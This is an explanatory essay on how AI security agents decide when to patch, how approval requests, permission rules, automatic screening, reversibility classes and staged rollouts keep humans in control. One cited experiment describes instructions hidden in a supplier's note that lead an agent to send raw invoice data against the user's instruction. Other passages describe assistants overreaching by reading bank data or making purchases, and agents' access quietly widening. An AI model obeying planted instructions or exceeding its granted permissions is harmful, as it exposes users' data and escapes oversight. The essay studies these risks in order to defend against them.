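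On the day of release, a patch from this sample had about an 18% chance of being bad. After 17.5 days, about half of the bad patches had been exposed, so a patch that still looked good had about a 10% chance of being bad. If a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch, as in the clinic's original figures, patching on the first day is better under the rule when the chance of a break-in is above 1.8%. After 17.5 days, this threshold falls to about 1%. During the clinic's vaccination campaign, when an outage would cost three times as much, the thresholds rise to about 5.4% and 2.9%.

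The rule is rough because it compares patching today with not patching, when the usual alternative is to patch next week. The 18% figure also probably overstates the danger to any one organisation, since a revised patch did not necessarily fail on every machine.

Beattie and colleagues concluded that 10 and 30 days after release are good times to patch, because reports of bad patches slowed noticeably after each point. They had no general figure for p(t), which depends on the organisation, so their advice rests almost entirely on how quickly people discovered faults in 20 old patches. At least half of the bad patches in that sample still looked fine on day 10. They also pointed out that waiting would work much less well if everyone did it, because somebody has to install a patch before anyone can report that it is broken.

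### Faster attacks, more flaws and shorter deadlines

Attackers have become much faster since 2002. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time to exploit a vulnerability, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks begin, on average, before a patch is available, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes as routine. Someone who waited 30 days to patch in 2018 would have been about a month ahead of the average attack, but by 2025 even someone who patched on the first day would have done so a week after the average attack began.

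These averages cover only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and they record the first attack on anyone. Most organisations are not the first victim. Publishing a patch can also increase the danger to those who haven't installed it, because criminals study the patch to learn what it fixes. According to research cited in *Not as easy as just update*, the volume of attacks using a vulnerability rises about 100,000-fold after public disclosure. Prompt patching can therefore prevent many attacks even when it comes too late to prevent the first.

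Most vulnerabilities are never exploited. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed vulnerabilities with a CVSS score of 7 or more that attackers were confirmed to have exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. That was 0.8% of disclosures, compared with less than 0.1% in 2022. According to Rapid7's longer *threat landscape report 2026*, the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its addition to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Unnoticed attacks would raise the 0.8%, but the true figure would have to be many times higher for most severe flaws to be under attack. Rapid7 sells security services, and its 2026 reports describe attacks in 2025, so they don't capture the effect of this year's AI models.

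AI is also finding flaws faster than people are fixing them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which lets companies use its Mythos model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company's status report described many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but that almost none had been patched. He found the data odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details, so the size of the backlog is hard to judge.

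Software makers face this backlog first, because administrators can't install patches that don't exist yet. As the makers release more patches, the backlog moves to administrators. A firm with one maintenance window a month has 12 chances a year to install patches, whether the makers release 50 or 500.

Official deadlines have tightened at the same time. CISA's June 2026 order gives US civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous combinations of flaw and machine. One administrator in the 2017 survey by Li and colleagues worked to deadlines of 5, 10 or 30 days, depending on severity. In the 2018 survey by Tiefenau and colleagues, 28 of the 67 administrators needed more than a week to update all their systems. A three-day deadline rules out a 10-day wait and can easily expire before the next maintenance window.

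### Now or later

A non-expert often sees this conflict only as a question about whether to install an update now or later. To answer well, they have to compare the risk of attack with the risk of disruption, but the question may not include information about either. One obvious way to avoid the comparison is to give the same answer every time.

Suppose a firm receives 500 patches a year. If it installs each one immediately, five will each cause a $20,000 outage. If it waits 30 days, other people will have discovered half of the faulty ones. But attackers exploit four of the 500 vulnerabilities, and waiting to patch any one of those four carries a 10% chance of a $200,000 break-in. These figures are invented, except for the share of vulnerabilities exploited, which is roughly what Rapid7 found. They leave out attacks that happen before a patch exists, since no patching policy can stop those.

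| Policy | Expected outage cost | Expected attack cost | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always patch at once | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Always wait 30 days | $50,000 | $80,000 | $130,000 |
| Patch the four at once, wait on the rest | $50,400 | $0 | $50,400 |
| Same, but recognise only two of the four in time | $50,200 | $40,000 | $90,200 |

Sorting the patches is best if somebody can quickly recognise the dangerous ones. If the firm recognises only one of the four in time, its expected cost is $110,100, which is more than if it installed everything immediately. Installing every patch immediately is therefore a sensible fallback for people who have no good way to sort them, especially if their computers are easy to restart and repair.

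But that policy treats every machine alike. It would restart the shop's tills in December and change the configuration of a certified scanner. In a factory, it could stop a controller mid-process. An average cost of $20,000 per outage is a poor guide to the harm in any of these cases. An organisation may need to rule out some changes, however urgent the patch is.

"Always wait" fails for the opposite reason, because it gives attackers the same 30 days on an exposed server as on a spare laptop. People also fall into it easily, since they notice disruption more readily than protection. One administrator told Li and colleagues that applying updates had become more of a problem than not applying them, so "Production machines, they don't get updates". Li and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax as an example of the harm that failing to patch a known vulnerability can do.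 The breach exposed personal data on more than 140 million people.

An agent that lets the user choose only between now and later also leaves out useful options. The clinic's manager might want to install the update after the last appointment at six, or block uploads today and patch on Sunday, but would have no way to tell the agent so.

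## How a request for approval can be made understandable

Suppose the agent wants to patch the clinic's booking server and asks the manager to approve this command:

```
sudo apt-get install --only-upgrade clinic-booking && sudo systemctl restart clinic-booking
```

The command installs the latest version of the booking software and restarts it. An administrator could see this in seconds, but the command doesn't show the patient records at risk, the vaccination campaign or the old label printer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, calls this kind of difficulty "semantic, not numerical". People have to judge consequences such as spending or deletion, but the technical names of an agent's tools don't indicate them.

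### What a request should contain

To decide, the manager needs to know what will change, what may stop working, what happens if she does nothing, how sure the agent is, and whether anyone can undo the change. With the clinic's invented figures, the same request might read:

> Update the booking software now?
>
> - What will change: The new version closes a flaw in the document upload page. Online booking will stop for about five minutes.
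> - What may stop working: There is roughly a 1 in 10 chance that the new version breaks online booking. Nobody has tested it with your label printer.
> - If you do nothing: There is roughly a 1 in 10 chance that an attacker gets in within 14 days and can copy your patient records.
> - How sure this is: Your server definitely has the flaw. Both chances are rough estimates.
> - Undoing it: The update converts your booking records, and converting them back takes about two and a half days.
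> - Another choice: You could switch off uploads today and update on Sunday. Patients couldn't send documents until then.

Microsoft's usable security team wrote similar advice for the company's engineers. *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings*, by Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, lists eight things that a good warning explains, including the harm a wrong decision could do, the evidence, the user's options and what each option will do. The list leaves out whether the action can be reversed and how certain the system is. These matter more for an agent that is about to convert a database than for a warning about a website, which the user can leave.

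The list also includes a recommendation, usually to take the safer option. Here the safer option isn't obvious, because updating risks an outage and waiting risks an attack.

Salerno and colleagues ask for clearer information about reversibility and for permission systems that distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. If a manager could answer "don't restart this server before Sunday" instead of "no", the agent would have no reason to look for another way to restart it today.

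Microsoft's engineers also learned to interrupt people only when those people could realistically reach the right decision, whether or not there was an attack. The manager can judge the timing in the rewritten request, because she knows what is happening at the clinic this week. But better wording won't let her judge whether the new version closes the flaw.

### Asking what the owner knows

One of the eight items is the unique knowledge that the user has and the system lacks. The Register (2012) published a list of six that also includes it. An agent can ask the user for this knowledge directly. Saxe similarly says that easy software flaws require no real knowledge of what the software is for or who should be allowed to do what, which implies that the hard ones do require it.

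A good question for the clinic's manager is "What does a morning offline cost you?" Suppose the manager answers that patients normally make 100 bookings a morning, worth $40 each, but will make 300 a morning this week. A morning offline then costs $4,000 in a normal week and $12,000 in this one. If a failed update would stop booking for five half-days, B (the cost of an unplanned outage) is $20,000 in a normal week and $60,000 in this one. If q (the chance of an attack) is 10%, blocking uploads becomes cheaper than patching now once B passes $36,250, or $7,250 per half-day. The agent should therefore recommend patching now in a normal week and blocking uploads in this one.

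The agent could ask the manager whether a morning offline would cost more or less than about $7,000, which is much easier to answer than a request for an exact figure. That threshold depends on the agent's own estimate of q, falling to $4,750 if q is 5% and rising to $12,250 if q is 20%. If the manager puts the cost at $2,000, the choice is the same across that range, but at $10,000 it depends on q. The agent shouldn't ask if no plausible answer would change the remedy.

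Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an assistant's recommendations on everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading each recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%, and 76% of the correct ones, compared with 61%. The questions made people more willing to agree but no better at spotting faults. The rule for judging reviewers uses the ratio of faulty recommendations accepted to correct ones accepted, which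 was 0.68 with questions and 0.64 without.

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault concerned something it had asked about, and 43% when the fault concerned something else. A manager who has just explained what downtime costs may therefore be especially likely to miss a mistake about downtime. The agent could repeat her answer next to the plan ("You said a morning offline costs $12,000 this week, so the restart is on Sunday at 20:00"). This would at least make a contradiction easier to see, although the experiment did not test it.

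### An experiment with four approval screens

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when a request describes consequences. They focused on actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

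The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens:

- The conventional screen gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed screen added exactly what the agent would do, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log screen added the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done so far, in order of time.
- The consequence screen had the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in plain words just above the buttons.

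The consequence screen might show that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It never showed whether this broke the instruction, so the volunteers had to judge that themselves. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about unsafe ones.

| | Conventional | Detailed | Log | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
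| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Confidence error (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The confidence error, or Brier score, compares how sure people were with how often they were right. Someone who always said they were 50% sure would score 0.25. Confidence became more accurate with each screen.

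Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information, which took them more time and effort to use. Rearranging the same facts around the consequence seems to have helped further. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen than with the log, but the evidence that it reduced unsafe approvals is weak. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, with a 95% range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

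The consequence screen did no better than the log when the danger depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too short to explain a long chain, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

The statement also has to be right. Every statement in the experiment was, but in a separate test the software that finds these consequences recognised 107 of 120 forbidden actions, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. A confident statement that leaves out the danger could be worse than a log, so the researchers recommend linking each claim to its evidence and showing where information is missing.

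Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than an administrator would normally see. If only 5 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the consequence screen would stop one or two more unsafe requests than the conventional screen, but it would also lead people to refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. If those were security fixes, about 58 vulnerabilities would stay open for longer. If nearly every request were safe, people would probably refuse less often but also read less carefully.

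The volunteers had to recognise when an action broke an instruction they could read, which is similar to noticing that an update would restart the server during the vaccination campaign. None of the requests concerned patches, so the experiment has little bearing on whether people can judge if a patch works.

### Choosing how much to allow

Many agents offer only "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". "Always allow" often covers a whole tool, so someone who chooses it to let an agent search a sales folder may also let it search every other folder on the computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a program that offers narrower choices, such as this file, this folder or the folder above it. ConLeash then allows later actions within the chosen limits and asks for approval again when the agent tries to go beyond them.

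Sixteen people tried ConLeash and a conventional permission screen, completing three tasks with each. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional screen. ConLeash's lasting permissions were all limited in scope. They let 41.9% of the agent's actions proceed without another prompt, which should reduce approval fatigue.

Participants rated ConLeash better on informed consent, disruption, ease of deciding and confidence in what they had allowed. The largest gap was in confidence, with a median of 5 out of 5 against 3. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

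These results show that people use narrower options and like having them, but not that they choose the right ones. The group was small, and more than half used AI agents every day. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always allow" simply to get rid of prompts, yet they seldom chose it on the conventional screen. They may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching.

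Participants also wrote 48 rules of their own in ordinary language, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. This rule could reasonably mean that the agent must not delete the photos or that it must not even open them, so an agent given such a rule should ask the user which they meant.

In a further test on records of 50 real work sessions, ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, while "Always allow" would have flagged none. But the researchers identified the 291 using ConLeash's own definition of a limit, so the result is little help in estimating how many of them the users would have minded.

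The request might let the clinic's manager approve only this update tonight, any update to the booking software outside opening hours, or any update to any machine at any time. She can choose among these without understanding the flaw, because they differ in when and where the agent may act. She may still not realise that an update to one program can break another.

### One remedy, a short list or all of them

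An agent that recommends a single remedy saves the manager time but gives her little to compare it with. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without the AI's answer. The second group made more accurate decisions and repeated the AI's mistakes less often, though they also disagreed with it slightly more often when it was right.

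Simply adding a second option may not help. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who saw an alternative to the AI's suggestion relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who saw only the suggestion. The researchers attribute this to the alternative being even worse whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong. A request that offers the clinic only "patch now" or "do nothing" has the same weakness, because the manager can reject "do nothing" without thinking of blocking uploads.

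The length of the list can reflect how unsure the agent is. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested this with 450 people on three tasks, one of which was identifying objects in photographs. Some people saw a fixed-length list of likely answers, while others saw a list that was longer when the AI model was less certain. Those who saw the varying list answered more accurately on all three tasks.

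The clinic's agent could do something similar by listing every remedy that might be cheapest. If q is between 5% and 15% and B is between $20,000 and $60,000, only patching now and blocking uploads qualify. Waiting and disconnecting always cost more within those ranges, so the agent can leave them off the first screen, provided the manager can still open the full list or suggest something else.

Evidence is mixed on whether too many options make people choose badly or not at all. This effect, called choice overload, is the usual argument against a full list. Some experiments found a strong effect, others found none or the opposite, and reviews that combine them reach different conclusions about whether there is an effect on average. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) found that offering donors more charities improved both donations and the donors' experience.

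The stronger reason for a short list is that the clinic's manager has to understand each remedy before she can compare it with the others. Unlike donors, who know which causes they care about, she may not know what half the remedies do. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering few options, describing how they differ and putting the most likely one first. It also suggests preselecting the first option where appropriate, so that people needn't read the rest. Preselection is convenient for low-stakes choices such as picking a photo filter, but it would defeat the purpose of asking the manager to approve a risky change.

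### Making people slow down

Designers can also add friction, a step that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on decision support for pilots, describes several kinds, such as asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer or making them wait for it. Mitchell and colleagues call for friction at important points in an agent's work.

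Le, Miller and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that such methods can reduce reliance on wrong advice, but take longer and can lower trust. Radiologists who made their own judgement first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. Earlier studies had found that showing the explanation only after people had made a first decision reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but it did not do so in the *Contrastive Explanations* experiment.

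Before showing its recommendation, the agent would do better to ask the clinic's manager whether anything must stay online this week than to ask her to choose a remedy, since she would mostly be guessing at the remedy. She can answer the first question in seconds, before the recommendation can anchor her judgement. The agent should save longer delays for changes that are hard to undo, because if every routine update came with a 30-second wait, she would soon click through the waits out of habit.

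### When more information makes things worse

A longer request can hide the important part. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people supervise a web agent that showed every step of its work. The participants found the record long and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

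The researchers then tried several shorter designs. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. They found the most with a summary that compared the result with the task's requirements. In a final study, also with 12 people, a screen that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. But their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

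People's confidence is a poor guide to whether a request for approval has worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people failed to fix a hidden defect in 43 tasks for which they also rated their confidence. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those tasks (79%), so an "Are you sure?" button would have stopped few people.

An explanation can make people more likely to follow good advice without helping them reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding an explanation raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

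In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation did not raise it further (48.8%) but made them more confident.

In another experiment, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. The group that saw explanations followed more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, though they still failed to correct over half of its mistakes. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference was large.

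The contrast may arise because a reader can check an argument about a written question against the question itself, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. If so, an agent's explanations should help the manager most when she can check their claims herself. She can compare "booking will be off from 10:00 to 10:05" with her diary and find out whether the label printer still works. But if the agent explains that its patch blocks every route to the patient records, she has nothing to check that against, and a clearer explanation may only make her more likely to believe it.

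## How limits, staged rollout and rollback keep changes under control

A clinic manager who can't judge a patch can still limit the damage a bad one does. Before the agent starts, she can decide what it may do without her approval. The software can then try each change on a small scale, monitor for problems and reverse the change if necessary. These controls reduce how much depends on a single approval.

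### Rules set in advance

A standing rule sets in advance what the agent may do alone, what it must ask about, or what it must never do. The manager might let the agent read server logs at any time, make it ask before restarting the booking server, and forbid it to delete patient records. She can write these rules before an alarming message about a critical flaw influences her.

In August 2026, Yan ran the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to test how well such rules protect people. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, including handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. In the other seven, the assistant overreached, going beyond what the user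 had asked for, such as by reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

Participants used one of three arrangements:

- Approval of every action: 34 people allowed or refused all 18.
- Automatic screening: an AI model let eight required actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 people in this group.
- User-written rules: 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

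| | Approval of every action | Automatic screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action, with a 95% range from 8 to 32. The 14.5-point gap between rules and automatic screening was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

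Most of the rules left the decision until the assistant asked for approval. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". In the group with rules, 148 cases of overreach went ahead. People approved 133 of them when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for actions that used private information. Both of those actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work, but people wrote their rules before seeing the day's actions. If everyone had chosen "never" for them and otherwise behaved the same, the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach, as much as the group with automatic screening.

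The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more of what they saw. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected. Selection may also have contributed, because the assistant never asked people who had chosen "never", and they were probably the most cautious. Participants in all three groups reported feeling a similarly high degree of control, so their impressions would not have revealed the difference.

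The participants risked no real money or data, and none of the actions was a security fix. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The categories were broad, and "ask" is a reasonable answer when a category contains both a taxi the user needs and a lounge pass they don't.

### Automatic screening

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a separate AI model checks each action the commercial coding agent is about to take. The model blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

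Anthropic compared this screening with human approval in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The people in Yan's experiment did much better, refusing more than half of the overreach they were asked about under the first two arrangements. They read plain descriptions instead of commands and answered at most 18 requests. The experiment's screening model also flagged every case of overreach, but people made the final decision and approved 46% of the cases. Good detection therefore adds little protection if a tired or trusting person can still approve the action.

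Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the testers worked on code that wasn't theirs. The company doesn't report what share of safe commands auto mode would have blocked, which matters because a screen that blocked everything would score 100%. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, at least for commands that look dangerous.

A patch that leaves one route to the patient records open doesn't look dangerous. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and a patch to the clinic's booking server could well be one. Asking people to approve whole plans may help them review such changes. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for individual actions but 39% of the plans it presents, although some users may simply have wanted a different plan.

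### How rules go wrong

A manager's rule may no longer suit the situation by the time the agent applies it. "Install booking updates at any time" may work well until vaccination week. "Never restart the server in working hours" protects bookings, but it also delays a patch until evening, even when attackers are breaking into similar servers.

The software can also misapply a sound rule. To enforce "never delete anything", it has to identify which of the agent's tools delete things. Yan built a program that does this from the tools' descriptions. In tests with simulated "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it.

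Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems. They looked for rules that are easy to write, are mathematically precise and give the same result every time the software applies them. No system fully achieved all three. A rule in ordinary English is easy to write, for example, but software usually needs an AI model to interpret it, and the model may get it wrong. Michael and Roesner also examined five commercial agents, whose users often had to choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

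Rules also tend to widen, because each new exception immediately saves the user some trouble. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run. Such a rule sounds specific but permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules this broad.

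The agent's own access can grow in a similar way. Kale, an engineer who reviews AI systems before companies start using them, warns that an agent set up only to investigate should not gradually start changing access policies or isolating machines without anyone noticing. One remedy is to give every permission an expiry date. If a permission expires after six months and the manager forgets to renew it, the agent starts asking for approval again instead of keeping a power that nobody remembers granting.

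### A fixed list of permitted actions

A stricter approach is to build an agent that can take only a few actions. Koutidis and colleagues designed such a system for security operations centres. The AI model reads about an incident and can choose from six actions: block a network address, stop a running process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script that the central management software supplies.

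The model never writes the command itself. To block an address, it supplies only the name of the action and the address. The management software then makes three checks:

1. Is the action on the list?
2. Does the input have the right form? A network address must look like one, so a file name or an extra command would fail.
3. Does the finished command use only approved programs and contain no suspicious characters?

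If the request passes, the management software fills in a command template for the machine's operating system, and a small program on that machine runs the resulting command. The system limits how many actions it takes at once and waits a set time before repeating an action on the same target. It also records each command with the model's reasons and the result. Operators can require manual approval for every action.

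This design sharply limits what a model can do when it makes a mistake. It can't issue a command that wipes a disk, because no template contains one. But the checks cover only the form of an action, not whether it is wise. A request to block the address of the clinic's payment company would pass, because the address is valid, and patients would then be unable to pay. The clinic could add a list of addresses that the agent must never block, which someone who knows the business could write without security training.

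The list also limits which remedies the agent can use. Koutidis and colleagues note that their six actions favour containing an attack, and that patching or reversing a configuration change would need a longer list or a person's approval. For the clinic, a longer list might include "switch off uploads" and "install the maker's current version of the booking software after 20:00". Each addition makes the agent more useful but also gives it another way to cause an outage.

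### Matching authority to consequences

An agent that can read logs without approval doesn't need the same freedom to disconnect a server. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) matches five levels of autonomy to the complexity and risk of each task. In May 2026, CISA and five partner agencies published guidance on AI agents. According to TechInformed, it calls for human approval of high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

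Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn reversibility into five classes, each with a suggested level of freedom:

- R0, no effect: the agent acts alone.
- R1, restorable: the agent can put everything back exactly as it was, so it acts and then notifies someone.
- R2, compensable: a known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost. The agent asks, or stays within a budget approved in advance.
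- R3, hard to recover: recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The agent asks each time.
- R4, irreversible: the agent never acts on its own.

Under this scheme, three of the clinic's five remedies (patching, blocking uploads and disconnecting) fall in R3 because they affect whether a service is available. The other two, waiting and accepting the risk, change nothing on the server, so they seem to fall in R0, where the agent could choose them without telling anyone. But waiting was by far the most expensive remedy when the chance of an attack was 10%. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility can't replace a judgement of severity, and the clinic's case shows why an agent also needs limits on inaction.

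Here is one way for the clinic to combine the two:

| Remedy | Undoing it | What could go wrong | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch now | About two and a half days | No online booking for days | Ask each time |
| Block uploads, patch later | Minutes for the block | Patients can't send documents | Block alone for up to 12 hours and notify; ask before patching |
| Wait for maintenance | Impossible once an attack succeeds | An attacker copies patient records | Wait alone only if the risk is low; otherwise ask |
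| Disconnect | Minutes | No online booking | Ask, unless an attack is under way |
| Accept the risk | As for waiting | An attack at any later date | Never decide alone |

The manager can fill in much of this table herself, because she knows that a few hours without uploads is a nuisance and days without bookings is a crisis. If the agent is allowed to block uploads at two in the morning, it can close the known route of attack while she sleeps, which gives her time to think about the patch.

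Classifying actions takes judgement, and people disagree about it. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched the project's existing draft classes. The class can also depend on circumstances. An update that is easy to reverse on a spare laptop may be hard to reverse on the booking server.

### One update, step by step

The firm with 200 laptops and an outdated document reader might install a new version with a fault nobody knows about, which stops the ten laptops in the accounts department from printing invoices.

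The agent first tries the new version on a spare laptop, where files open normally. This rules out a fault that would affect every machine. But the spare laptop has no invoicing software, so the trial misses the printing fault.

Some changes can be tested more realistically. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes an agent that proposes rules about who may sign in to an organisation's systems and under what conditions. A new rule can start in report-only mode, which records how the rule would have affected real sign-ins but doesn't block anyone.

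Before changing a laptop that somebody uses, the agent saves a copy of the machine's current state, called a snapshot. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, permission to write it back, and certainty that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A snapshot meets only the first requirement.

The staged rollout then updates five laptops on Monday, 20 on Tuesday, 75 on Wednesday and the last 100 on Thursday. If the agent picks laptops at random, there is a 23% chance that Monday's five include one from accounts, and a 75% chance that an accounts laptop has the update by the end of Tuesday. An administrator can ensure that Monday's group includes an accounts laptop by choosing one deliberately, which takes knowledge of the firm but not of security.

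Staging the update leaves some laptops vulnerable for longer. On this schedule, the average laptop gets the update a little over two days after the first group. With a week between groups, the average would be over 16 days, and half of the laptops would wait three weeks. But CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers because the company sent it to every machine at once.

Between stages, the agent runs health checks, which are automatic tests for signs of trouble. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta runs these checks on its own services. Meta's most useful checks compare machines that have received a change with similar machines that haven't. If both groups are slow on Monday morning, the change probably isn't the cause. When a check fails, most of Meta's systems automatically return to the previous version, while some pause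 and call an engineer.

False alarms were a serious problem at Meta because people ignored checks that failed too often. Over one year, the company cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting staff try a revised check on 30 days of past data. Loosening every check would also have reduced false alarms, but it would have made them miss real faults. Checks go out of date as services change, and some faults take hours of use to appear.

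Most of Meta's service owners never changed the default checks, so improving those defaults did more good than helping individual owners write better checks. If software engineers leave the defaults alone, the owner of a small firm surely will too. The checks that come with a security agent therefore matter more than the ones users can add.

A small firm can't rely on statistics the way Meta does, because one crash among five laptops could easily be a coincidence. On Monday afternoon, the administrator would learn more from asking someone in accounts to print an invoice than from counting crashes.

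Microsoft's sign-in agent rolls out a new rule in five phases, from small, low-risk groups to larger ones. An administrator can edit the plan and decides when to start each phase. If the rule blocks more than 10% of sign-ins, the rollout stops and the rule returns to report-only mode. An administrator who couldn't have predicted the rule's effects can see whether people can still work before extending it. But a serious fault can fall below the 10% limit. If a phase covers 100 equally active people and the rule locks out all five members of the payroll team, it blocks only about 5% of sign-ins.

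Suppose the firm's accounts laptop fails its printing test on Monday. The agent stops the rollout and rolls back five laptops instead of 200. The invoices print again, but the old document reader and its vulnerability are back.

Microsoft designed one of its rollback systems to exclude security fixes, because the code they replace is typically easier to attack. *Known Issue Rollback* (Vernon, 2021) explains that Windows keeps the old code next to many of its new fixes and can switch back to it through a setting. In spring 2020, Microsoft used this system to reverse a faulty fix on 236 million devices within about three days. Microsoft's current documentation still excludes security fixes from the system. Administrators can often uninstall a security update instead, but Microsoft's *Understanding the risks* warns that this sometimes causes data loss.

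A security agent should therefore add a temporary protection as part of the rollback, such as switching off the reader's vulnerable feature, and report that the flaw is still there. Likewise, the clinic could block uploads if it had to go back to the old booking software.

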